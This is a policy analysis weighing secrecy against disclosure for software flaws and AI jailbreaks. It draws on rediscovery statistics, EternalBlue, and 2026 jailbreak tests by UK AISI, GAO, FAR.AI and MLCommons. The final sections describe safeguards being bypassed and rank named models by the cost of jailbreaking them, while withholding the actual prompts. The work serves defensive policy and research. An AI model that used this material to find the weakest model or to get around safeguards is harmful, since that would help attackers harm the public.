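In the first row, a flaw stays secret for five years because nobody tells the developer or the developer does nothing. Publication is then better if it leads to a repair within about eight months. In the second row, the finder reports the flaw privately and the developer fixes it in three months. Publication would then have to lead to a repair within 16 hours to do as well. At the low rate, a private report to a developer who acts on it is therefore much better than silence or immediate publication.

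When rediscovery is unlikely during the repair, exposure is roughly rT²/2, so halving the repair time cuts it to about a quarter. This is why a one-week repair at the high rate leaves about as little exposure as a three-month repair at the low one. When rediscovery is almost certain, exposure is close to T − 1/r, so secrecy reduces it only by the average wait before somebody hostile finds the flaw, which is one month at 12 discoveries a year.

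In this model, publishing a flaw always increases exposure if it doesn't speed up the repair. The extreme case is a flaw that nobody will ever repair, such as a weakness in copies of an open-weight model. Publishing it adds an average of 1/r years of exposure, which is about 17.5 years at the low rate and one month at the high rate. If many people are looking for a flaw, keeping it secret gains so little time that even a modest benefit from publication could outweigh it.

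### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most serious omission is that it treats a flaw known to one criminal group as no worse than a flaw known to thousands of people. Correcting this would probably favor secrecy. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed to a limited group. Attacks on the flaws disclosed to everyone spread faster and reached more targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. If publication made each year of exposure ten times as harmful, it would be the better choice in the first row only if it led to a repair within about 24 days, and in the third only if it did so within about 15.

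Publication can also help people unaffected by the original flaw, a benefit that a calculation about that flaw alone leaves out. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and agencies once released personal data with the names removed, believing this made it anonymous. Some experts had doubts, but organizations took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in the released data, including Netflix viewing histories. That work also led to a mathematical way of limiting how much a data set can reveal about any one person.

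Publishing weaknesses also supports public accountability. Swire (2001) argued that government agencies, which face no market pressure, and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of telephone and data network failures secret, because terrorists might use them to choose targets. *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (Schneier, 2004) argued that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security. However, accountability rarely requires publishing a working attack if the developer reports how serious the weakness was and how long it took to fix.

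A government may also want to use the flaw. According to Anderson, the US government preferred to hear first about flaws in some products so that police or intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while, and it encouraged vendors to release patches only once outsiders were exploiting them too. At the low rate, an agency can use a flaw for five years while its own citizens face hostile users of it for eight months on average. The agency may find that trade-off acceptable, but it looks much worse at the high rate, where hostile parties would have the flaw for five months out of six.

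The model also treats the repair time T as fixed, although a finder can influence it. Anderson found that vendors often kept quiet about flaws and released patches only when publicity forced them to. One vendor spent the whole notice period arguing internally about which department was to blame. A credible threat to publish can shorten T without exposing anyone yet. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) summarizes earlier work showing that the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to prepare a patch but short enough to make it act. For software, 90 days became the usual deadline.

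Such a deadline protects users only under certain conditions. Landolt and colleagues list three:

- Attackers don't already know about the flaw.
- The vendor can patch it before they find it independently.
- Users can install the patch before attackers work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

They argue that AI is undermining all three conditions, because attackers can use models to find flaws and to turn a patch into an attack within hours. The last condition matters less for a hosted AI model, because the developer makes the fix on its own servers and doesn't send out a patch that attackers could take apart.

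Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders a new model before the public gets it. In their mathematical game, this head start helps defenders, while releasing the model to attackers and defenders at once doesn't help defenders and can leave them worse off. The game's numbers come partly from a panel of language models' estimates of how capable each side would be, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Mozilla had such a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it used to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. A similar head start would make sense for knowledge of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

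Finally, the model assumes that a secret stays secret if its holders want it to. In February 2003 Citibank obtained a court order against reporting on cash-machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the hearing because they expected the order, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times.

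### Kerckhoffs's principle and AI models

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard ought to work even when the enemy knows all about it. This relies on what Petitcolas calls an easily replaceable secret, which in a cipher is the key. Without such a secret, we can't use the principle to assume that publishing a safeguard's weaknesses would do little harm, so these calculations may still be necessary.

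An AI model has no part that works like this. The weights of a hosted model are secret, but they are also the method, since they determine everything the model does. The developer can't replace them with random values. Training a new model is expensive, and a model trained in a similar way may have the same weakness. An attacker also doesn't need to know the weights to use a jailbreak. Hall and colleagues point out that engineers can usually separate the design of a security system from the private data that passes through it, but a model's training data shapes how the model behaves.

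Safety classifiers are easier to replace than the model. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow, so the company evidently doesn't rely on keeping that general design secret. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, though Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

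Replacing a classifier gives less assurance than changing a key. With a sound cipher, an attacker who tries every key faces 2^128 possibilities again after the user switches to a new 128-bit key. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a new classifier, and an attack on the old one may work on it with small changes. A classifier is also more vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer might notice them, but 100 guesses at a good cipher's key would have almost no chance of success.

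The closest thing to a key is the password or other credential that gives a vetted customer access to a model with fewer restrictions. The developer can cancel and replace it. The credential keeps strangers from using that model, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak that works through an ordinary account.

The principle is still useful as a warning to designers. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, explains that the aim is to be careful about which secrets to rely on, not to avoid them all. A developer should therefore assume that attackers will find any jailbreak it knows about, and shouldn't call a safeguard sound just because few people know how to get around it. Secrecy can still protect users for the few days or weeks that a repair takes, as long as the repair is under way.

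CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* uses Schneier's word "brittle" for a cipher that depends on a secret method, because the cipher permanently loses most of its protection once someone discovers the method. Secrecy about a jailbreak is less brittle for a hosted model, since the developer may be able to block the jailbreak after a leak. It is completely brittle for an open-weight model, because once the jailbreak leaks, no developer can repair the copies people already have.

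## Statistics on software flaws: rediscovery, repair and exploitation

Whether secrecy protects users depends largely on how often someone else finds the same flaw and how long it takes to repair. Researchers have measured both for ordinary software, where records go back much further than they do for AI models. Their results vary widely, mostly because they studied different kinds of flaw.

### How often a second person finds the same flaw

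A zero-day is a flaw with no public patch, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Groups that develop exploits rarely let outsiders see their stock, but one gave the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, data on 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its stock probably resembles that of a capable intelligence agency.

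Ablon and Bogart worked out when BUSBY found each flaw and when, if ever, an outsider made it public. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so they used methods from medical research that allow for patients who are still alive. From the 127 exploits with usable dates, they estimated that flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor whether the code was open or closed clearly affected this time, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

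They also calculated what share of a stockpile outsiders would disclose in a given period if the owner kept discarding flaws that were already public. The median was 5.76 percent over a year and 0.87 percent over 90 days.

The yearly figure is lower than the average life would suggest. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that outsiders disclosed about 13 percent of them in a year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). The lower figure is a median of yearly rates that varied a lot. It also comes from a larger set of exploits, including some whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. A flaw that stays unrepaired for five years is known to adversaries for about 17 months on average at the higher rate, and about eight months at the lower one.

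In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software makers' records of the flaws reported to them. They took 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 21.9% |
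| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version of the paper, from July 2017, gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the NSA might account for up to a third of all zero-days found in use each year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes that July, and the October revision dropped the claim about the NSA.

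The two samples contain different flaws. BUSBY's customers wanted flaws that would stay hidden, while many people who report Chrome flaws want a reward and take whatever they can find. More people probably find the easier flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those one category down.

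The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart waited for a flaw to become public, sometimes for more than a decade. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the patch came out, because people have little reason to send one after that. Their 12.7 percent therefore covers the time before a patch rather than a full year. If the average flaw stayed open for two months and second reports kept arriving at the same pace, the full-year equivalent would be about 56 percent. The pace would probably slow as people ran out of easy flaws, but 12.7 percent is still likely to be too low for a flaw that stays open all year. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one.

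Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, not how often foreign agencies find them and say nothing. Neither study could observe these secret discoveries, which matter most to people worried about government stockpiles. People in the trade also disagree about the numbers. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average life he had seen was closer to one year than seven.

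Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in a popular chatbot, so a jailbreak probably resembles a Chrome flaw more than one of BUSBY's. The higher rates are therefore a better starting point for AI models, although they come from a different kind of product.

### Whether disclosure speeds up repair

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether disclosing a flaw publicly makes vendors patch it faster. They combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

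If that ratio held throughout, a patch that would have taken another 100 days on average would take 40. But with immediate publication, attackers would know about the flaw for all 40 days. If it stayed secret, outsiders would have it for only a few of the 100 days on average, even at the higher of the two rediscovery rates from RAND's data. The result is therefore a better argument for a credible deadline than for immediate publication.

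The study is limited because people don't publish flaws at random. Some may publish because a vendor is slow or a flaw is already getting attention. The data are also from the early 2000s, and they show when vendors released patches, not when users installed them. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and in a separate study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a burst of attacks, which then declined.

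Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in many companies' software, has given vendors a fixed deadline for repairs since 2014. It normally publishes a flaw after 90 days even if the vendor hasn't fixed it, but allows up to 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. In 2022 it reported on 376 flaws from the previous three years, of which vendors had fixed 93 percent. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier, and vendors missed the deadline for only one flaw that year.

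These results show that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not that the deadline caused the improvement. Project Zero had no comparison group, and about two-thirds of the flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within a week of reporting it, naming the product but giving no technical details, so that other companies that use the product can prepare for a patch.

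### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

Since around 2010 the United States has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw for its own use or have it repaired. In November 2017 the White House published rules for it:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends reporting or keeping it.
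2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day. Those with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven working days to look for a consensus.
4. If that fails, the Equities Review Board, which represents ten departments and agencies, decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. An agency that objects to the result can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
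6. If the decision is to report the flaw, the agency that submitted it tells the vendor, within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year.

The White House had already described the main considerations in 2014. Ablon and Bogart list nine questions from Michael Daniel, then its cybersecurity coordinator. They include how much critical infrastructure uses the vulnerable system, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else used it. Daniel also asked how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether there was another way to get it, and whether the government could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it.

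He also asked how likely someone else was to discover the flaw, so the rediscovery studies bear directly on the decision. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was as high as his study suggested, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or examine them more strictly. But a single average is of little use to the board, because a flaw in a browser that thousands of people are testing needs a different estimate from one in obscure equipment.

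The process has a significant gap because its rules allow exceptions for agreements with foreign governments and private companies. A firm that sells an exploit to an agency can therefore make secrecy a condition of the sale, and the flaw may never reach the board.

The public can't check whether the board strikes a good balance. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it gave no total and didn't say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. In the first public figures from the equities process, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten held over from earlier years, but didn't say how many it kept.

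### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer without any mistake by the user. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and obtained a great deal of intelligence with it. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about.

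In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

On May 12, 2017, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted each victim's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 trusts, and hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins sharply slowed WannaCry's spread that day after finding a way to switch it off. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June a second program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue among other methods and caused damage that the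 White House put at about $10 billion.

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but many organizations had not installed it. Users of Windows XP and other old versions generally got a free patch only after the attack began. If the NSA had reported the flaw to Microsoft earlier, users would have had years to install a patch or replace their machines.

A rediscovery rate would not have predicted this disaster, because the NSA lost control of the flaw through theft. No outsider seems to have made the flaw public while the NSA was using it, and taken alone, that would have supported keeping it secret. But a theft can expose an entire stockpile at once. Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group with links to China had used versions of related NSA tools as early as March 2016, months before the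 Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an attack.

According to Herr and colleagues, one of five serious flaws in the NSA leak had already been found in use and patched by others. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but they warn that nobody knows how well the leaked tools represent the NSA's whole stock. Any agency deciding whether to keep a flaw or a list of working jailbreaks secret needs to consider the chance of theft as well as rediscovery.

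### More flaws than people can fix

AI sped up the discovery of software flaws in 2026. The public catalog of software flaws gives each one a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. (Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning.) Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of the flaws had been there for years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software has become worse.

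VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. That share has stayed stable while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. These figures include only attacks that someone noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Google uses a much narrower count. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers knew of 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 for all of 2025.

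So far, flaws found by AI don't seem especially useful to attackers. Poireault (2026) reports that just 1% of them have been exploited in the wild, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to rapid attacks on flaws that are already public, rather than to a surge in zero-days. They also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to develop attacks from patches.

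Repair has not kept pace with discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, and keeps a public record. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) later updated them:

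| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

So the share of reports with a patch doubled, while the number without one tripled. Other accounts of the same record look worse. A VulnCheck review, covered by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repair, though neither includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find with Mythos in their own products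 and patch quietly.

Some reports don't deserve a patch. Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376, of which they confirmed 94 percent. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic sent most reports without that check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data about flaws, and its tone is harsh, but independent experts have also had doubts. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

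### Rediscovery rates and deadlines in 2026

The old rediscovery rates are probably too low for popular open-source software. People with similar models are searching the same code, so they are likely to find many of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,650. VulnCheck takes the increase as a sign that others find flaws while Anthropic's reports are still queued. But Anthropic updates its ledger in large batches, so the rise may have been less sudden than it looks. Some duplicates may also be repeats of Anthropic's own findings.

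Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports an increase in rediscovery but gives no rate. From January 2027, the company will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. It will also wait 30 days after a patch, rather than 45, before sharing full technical details. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days. Vendors can get more time for critical infrastructure or a flaw in a technical standard.

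Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 helps more when flaws are rediscovered faster. At a rediscovery rate of 13 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw is about 3.5 percent in 90 days and 1 percent in 30, so 90 days looks reasonable. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chances would be about 30 percent and 11 percent. That would be a good reason to set the 30-day deadline, provided the maintainer could finish a patch in that time.

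Many maintainers can't repair flaws any faster. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that publicity helps when a vendor could work faster but doesn't. A volunteer with hundreds of reports may have no more time to give, and a short deadline then makes the flaw public before anyone has repaired it. Anthropic let some serious flaws pass its own 90-day deadline without publishing them, and in November it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

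So 90 days may be too long to keep a flaw secret and 30 too short to repair it. Deadlines alone can't solve this problem, but better reports might. Anthropic promises to include a patch or temporary remedy where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. Maintainers also need better ways to sort reports, since they can't treat every flaw as urgent. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues for setting priorities by severity scores together with evidence of exploitation, exposure and likely damage.

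Since October 26, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving too many to handle privately. It still accepts reports of serious flaws confidentially. Reporting minor flaws publicly when many people can find them with the same tools probably gives attackers little they couldn't get anyway, and it leaves the maintainers more time for the flaws where secrecy still matters.

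## Tests on AI models: how easily jailbreaks are found and fixed

How long a jailbreak should be kept secret depends partly on whether it is more like a software flaw or a broken cipher. Programmers can usually patch a software flaw without changing the rest of the program, but no small change could fix the ciphers in travel cards and police radios once researchers had broken them. A short embargo is enough if developers can repair jailbreaks quickly and permanently, but hiding a single jailbreak protects very little if attackers find another after every repair.

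### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

UK AISI has studied more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time this took varied greatly. Testers needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later. Davies, whose team did the work, said in his talk that month that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for requests about other harms. He also said that among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

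Davies calls time a rough measure. The 10-minute result came from an attack that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new one, so the 40-fold difference partly reflects the time saved by reusing a known attack. Nobody knows how long the earlier model would have taken to jailbreak if the attack had stayed private. But the comparison suggests that a public attack can save an expert hours of work if the developer hasn't blocked it, and would probably save a novice much more.

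The testers may also have had advantages that a criminal lacks. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the institute internal policy guidance, models without guardrails and unreleased versions of its safeguards. A criminal group could make up for some of this by working for weeks instead of hours.

Safeguards improved mainly because companies worked on them, and much less because models became more capable. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and a greater effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. A developer therefore can't assume that an old jailbreak will fail on its next model.

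Attackers' methods have improved too. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the hours experts spend finding a jailbreak may be a poor guide to how much work an attacker needs to do. Attackers can also keep trying. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7 percent chance of success.

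In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans from four public AI services: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two of them helped plan bombings and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. All four platforms' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending the account, but the staff got around them with common methods. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were workable.

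GAO needed only one plan from each platform, so its results don't show that the staff had universal jailbreaks. It also warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO says the information in the plans wasn't new, but the platforms put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. Output can therefore be dangerous even when every fact in it is public.

### Whether attackers find the same jailbreaks

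In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests unreleased models for developers, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' leading models. The count of "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks that Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, cited with Barton-Cooper comes from this research. The researchers started with 67 simple techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of 72 dangerous requests in any one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

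| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, because testers found no universal jailbreak in either model. All the costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably somewhat low, because the automatic judges missed about 24 percent of the successful attacks in a sample of answers that people checked.

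Nobody recorded how often separate people reported the same jailbreak, so these figures don't give a rediscovery rate like those for software flaws. For a model that is easy to jailbreak, that rate seems to hardly matter. About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If that share held for all 100 million combinations, more than six million would work. Two attackers would almost never find the same one, but each would soon find one that served the same purpose, so keeping a single combination secret would hardly slow anyone down.

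However, most of those millions would be variations on a few themes. The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, and random search exposed the same weak points. The expert's success rates were closely correlated with those of random search (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation) across the 10 pairings of the two weaker models with the five fields. So independent attackers are likely to find related jailbreaks, even if their wording differs.

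Jailbreaks also carried over between models. Timm and colleagues tried the same 500 expert-chosen combinations on every model. Since 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same field. That is at least half of those universal on Gemini. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak reported to one company may therefore help people attack another company's models, but models don't necessarily share weaknesses.

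The zeros don't prove that the two stronger models were secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but can work on the most robust models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GAO had also obtained attack plans from Claude and ChatGPT that spring, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Both results can be true because GAO's staff could adjust their approach for hours to get a single plan, while FAR.AI was looking for a fixed method that worked on most requests.

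The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, covers eight open-weight models from seven companies. MLCommons gave each model 264 prompts in 11 categories of harm, first unaltered and then combined with known types of attack. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. Requests about violent crime showed the largest change, from 1.56 to 16.67 percent, so the models' good record on plainly worded requests was a poor guide to their behavior under attack.

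Attacks that work on one open-weight model often fail on another. In MLCommons' tests, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points under attack for the three smaller models, while it fell for three of the five larger ones. MLCommons can't tell whether those three recognized the attacks, failed to understand them, or gave answers that the automatic judge scored wrongly.

The judge is a serious problem for this benchmark because it flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers as unsafe in a set that people had also labeled. Its error rate must have been lower in the main test, or it would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of answers there even if all of them had been safe. The exact rate is unknown, so the ranking of models is more useful than the percentages.

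### Whether developers can fix them

A developer can try to block only the exact prompt someone reported, or all similar prompts too. Blocking only the exact prompt is easy but achieves little. Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to work poorly because companies patch them, so they adapted the ideas behind those prompts instead.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested the more ambitious kind of repair on three models, including GPT-4o. Their best method trains a filter that screens requests:

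1. The developer collects one successful example of each type of attack.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 similar examples for each type.
3. The developer trains the filter to block these while letting harmless requests through.

Given one example from each of six types of attack, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6 percent, and of new variants by 93.6 percent. An attack that used to work half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts, or once in 31 for a new variant. In this respect a jailbreak looks much more like a software flaw than a broken cipher, because a small addition removed most of the danger without the need to replace the model.

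All five repair methods that Peng and colleagues compared led to more refusals of harmless requests, although the increase for the best one was minimal. The increase in practice may be larger, because the filter was trained on ordinary conversations from the same collection as the test. Small increases might also add up if a company adds repairs for months, which the researchers didn't test.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the new variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. The method also works only if the developer learns of a successful attack, through a report or its own monitoring. The models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for today's safeguards or for attackers who use AI to search for jailbreaks.

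There is less evidence from newer models. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The company may have improved safeguards only for biological weapons, though the test can't show what it changed. Timm and colleagues attribute the better results for Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards.

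Companies disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support them on known types of attack. But UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks even in models whose developers had fixed earlier ones, which supports Google's view if the goal is a model that nobody can jailbreak. Companies repair newer models, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but confidentiality agreements make it hard for outsiders to learn how long repairs usually take or how often they fail.

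None of this applies to copies of an open-weight model that people already have, since the developer can't patch them. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. That difference probably matters less than the inability to patch, because an attacker has to succeed only once and can then keep the altered copy.

Before releasing a model, developers can remove certain harmful material from its training data. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can keep the model from learning dangerous skills without making it less useful. It is unclear how precisely this works in practice.

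Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to keep closed models' weaknesses secret. In late 2025 UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed models, and the *International AI Safety Report* estimated the gap at less than a year. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a criminal who can't jailbreak today's best hosted model could get similar help within about a year from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. UK AISI thinks this delay is still valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

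### What the testers disclosed

| Test | Did it link results to named models? | What the testers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's timings | No | Jailbreaks and details of high-risk tasks |
| GAO | No, it named the four platforms but gave each one's results under a letter | Details of the attack plans |
| FAR.AI | Yes | Operational details, which governments, developers and established researchers can request |
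| MLCommons | Yes | Prompts, templates and code, which authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Little, since the test is public |

The organizations that tested current models all published that weaknesses exist and how severe they are, but withheld the working methods. Until late 2025, UK AISI had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Results that don't name the model are of little use to a customer choosing between AI services. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also spares those with poor safeguards from public pressure.

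Naming a weak model could send criminals to it, and FAR.AI warns that they might shop around for a model that will help them. But an attacker with the right tools could find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, so naming the model saves attackers little effort. Customers and legislators would have much more trouble finding out for themselves which models are weak. In Swire's terms, defenders learn a lot from this disclosure and attackers learn little.

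MLCommons' second reason for keeping its attacks and the workings of its judge secret was that developers could otherwise train their models to pass the test without making them safer.

### Which inputs are known

The earlier exposure calculation depended on how often hostile people find a flaw (r), how long a private repair takes (T), and how long a repair takes after publication (P). Tests on AI models give better evidence about some other inputs than about these three.

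| Input | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to find a jailbreak | Experts needed from 10 minutes to over seven hours; random search cost from $58 to at least $14,000 | Measured for a few models |
| Overlap between models | At least 116 of 500 combinations broke both weaker models, and none broke the stronger two | Measured once |
| Protection against new variants after a repair | 93.6 percent fewer successes | Measured on old models, with no attacker adapting to the repair |
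| Hostile discoveries a year (r) | No direct count | Guess |
| Private repair time (T) | Isolated cases | Guess |
| Repair time after publication (P) | No comparison for AI models | Guess |
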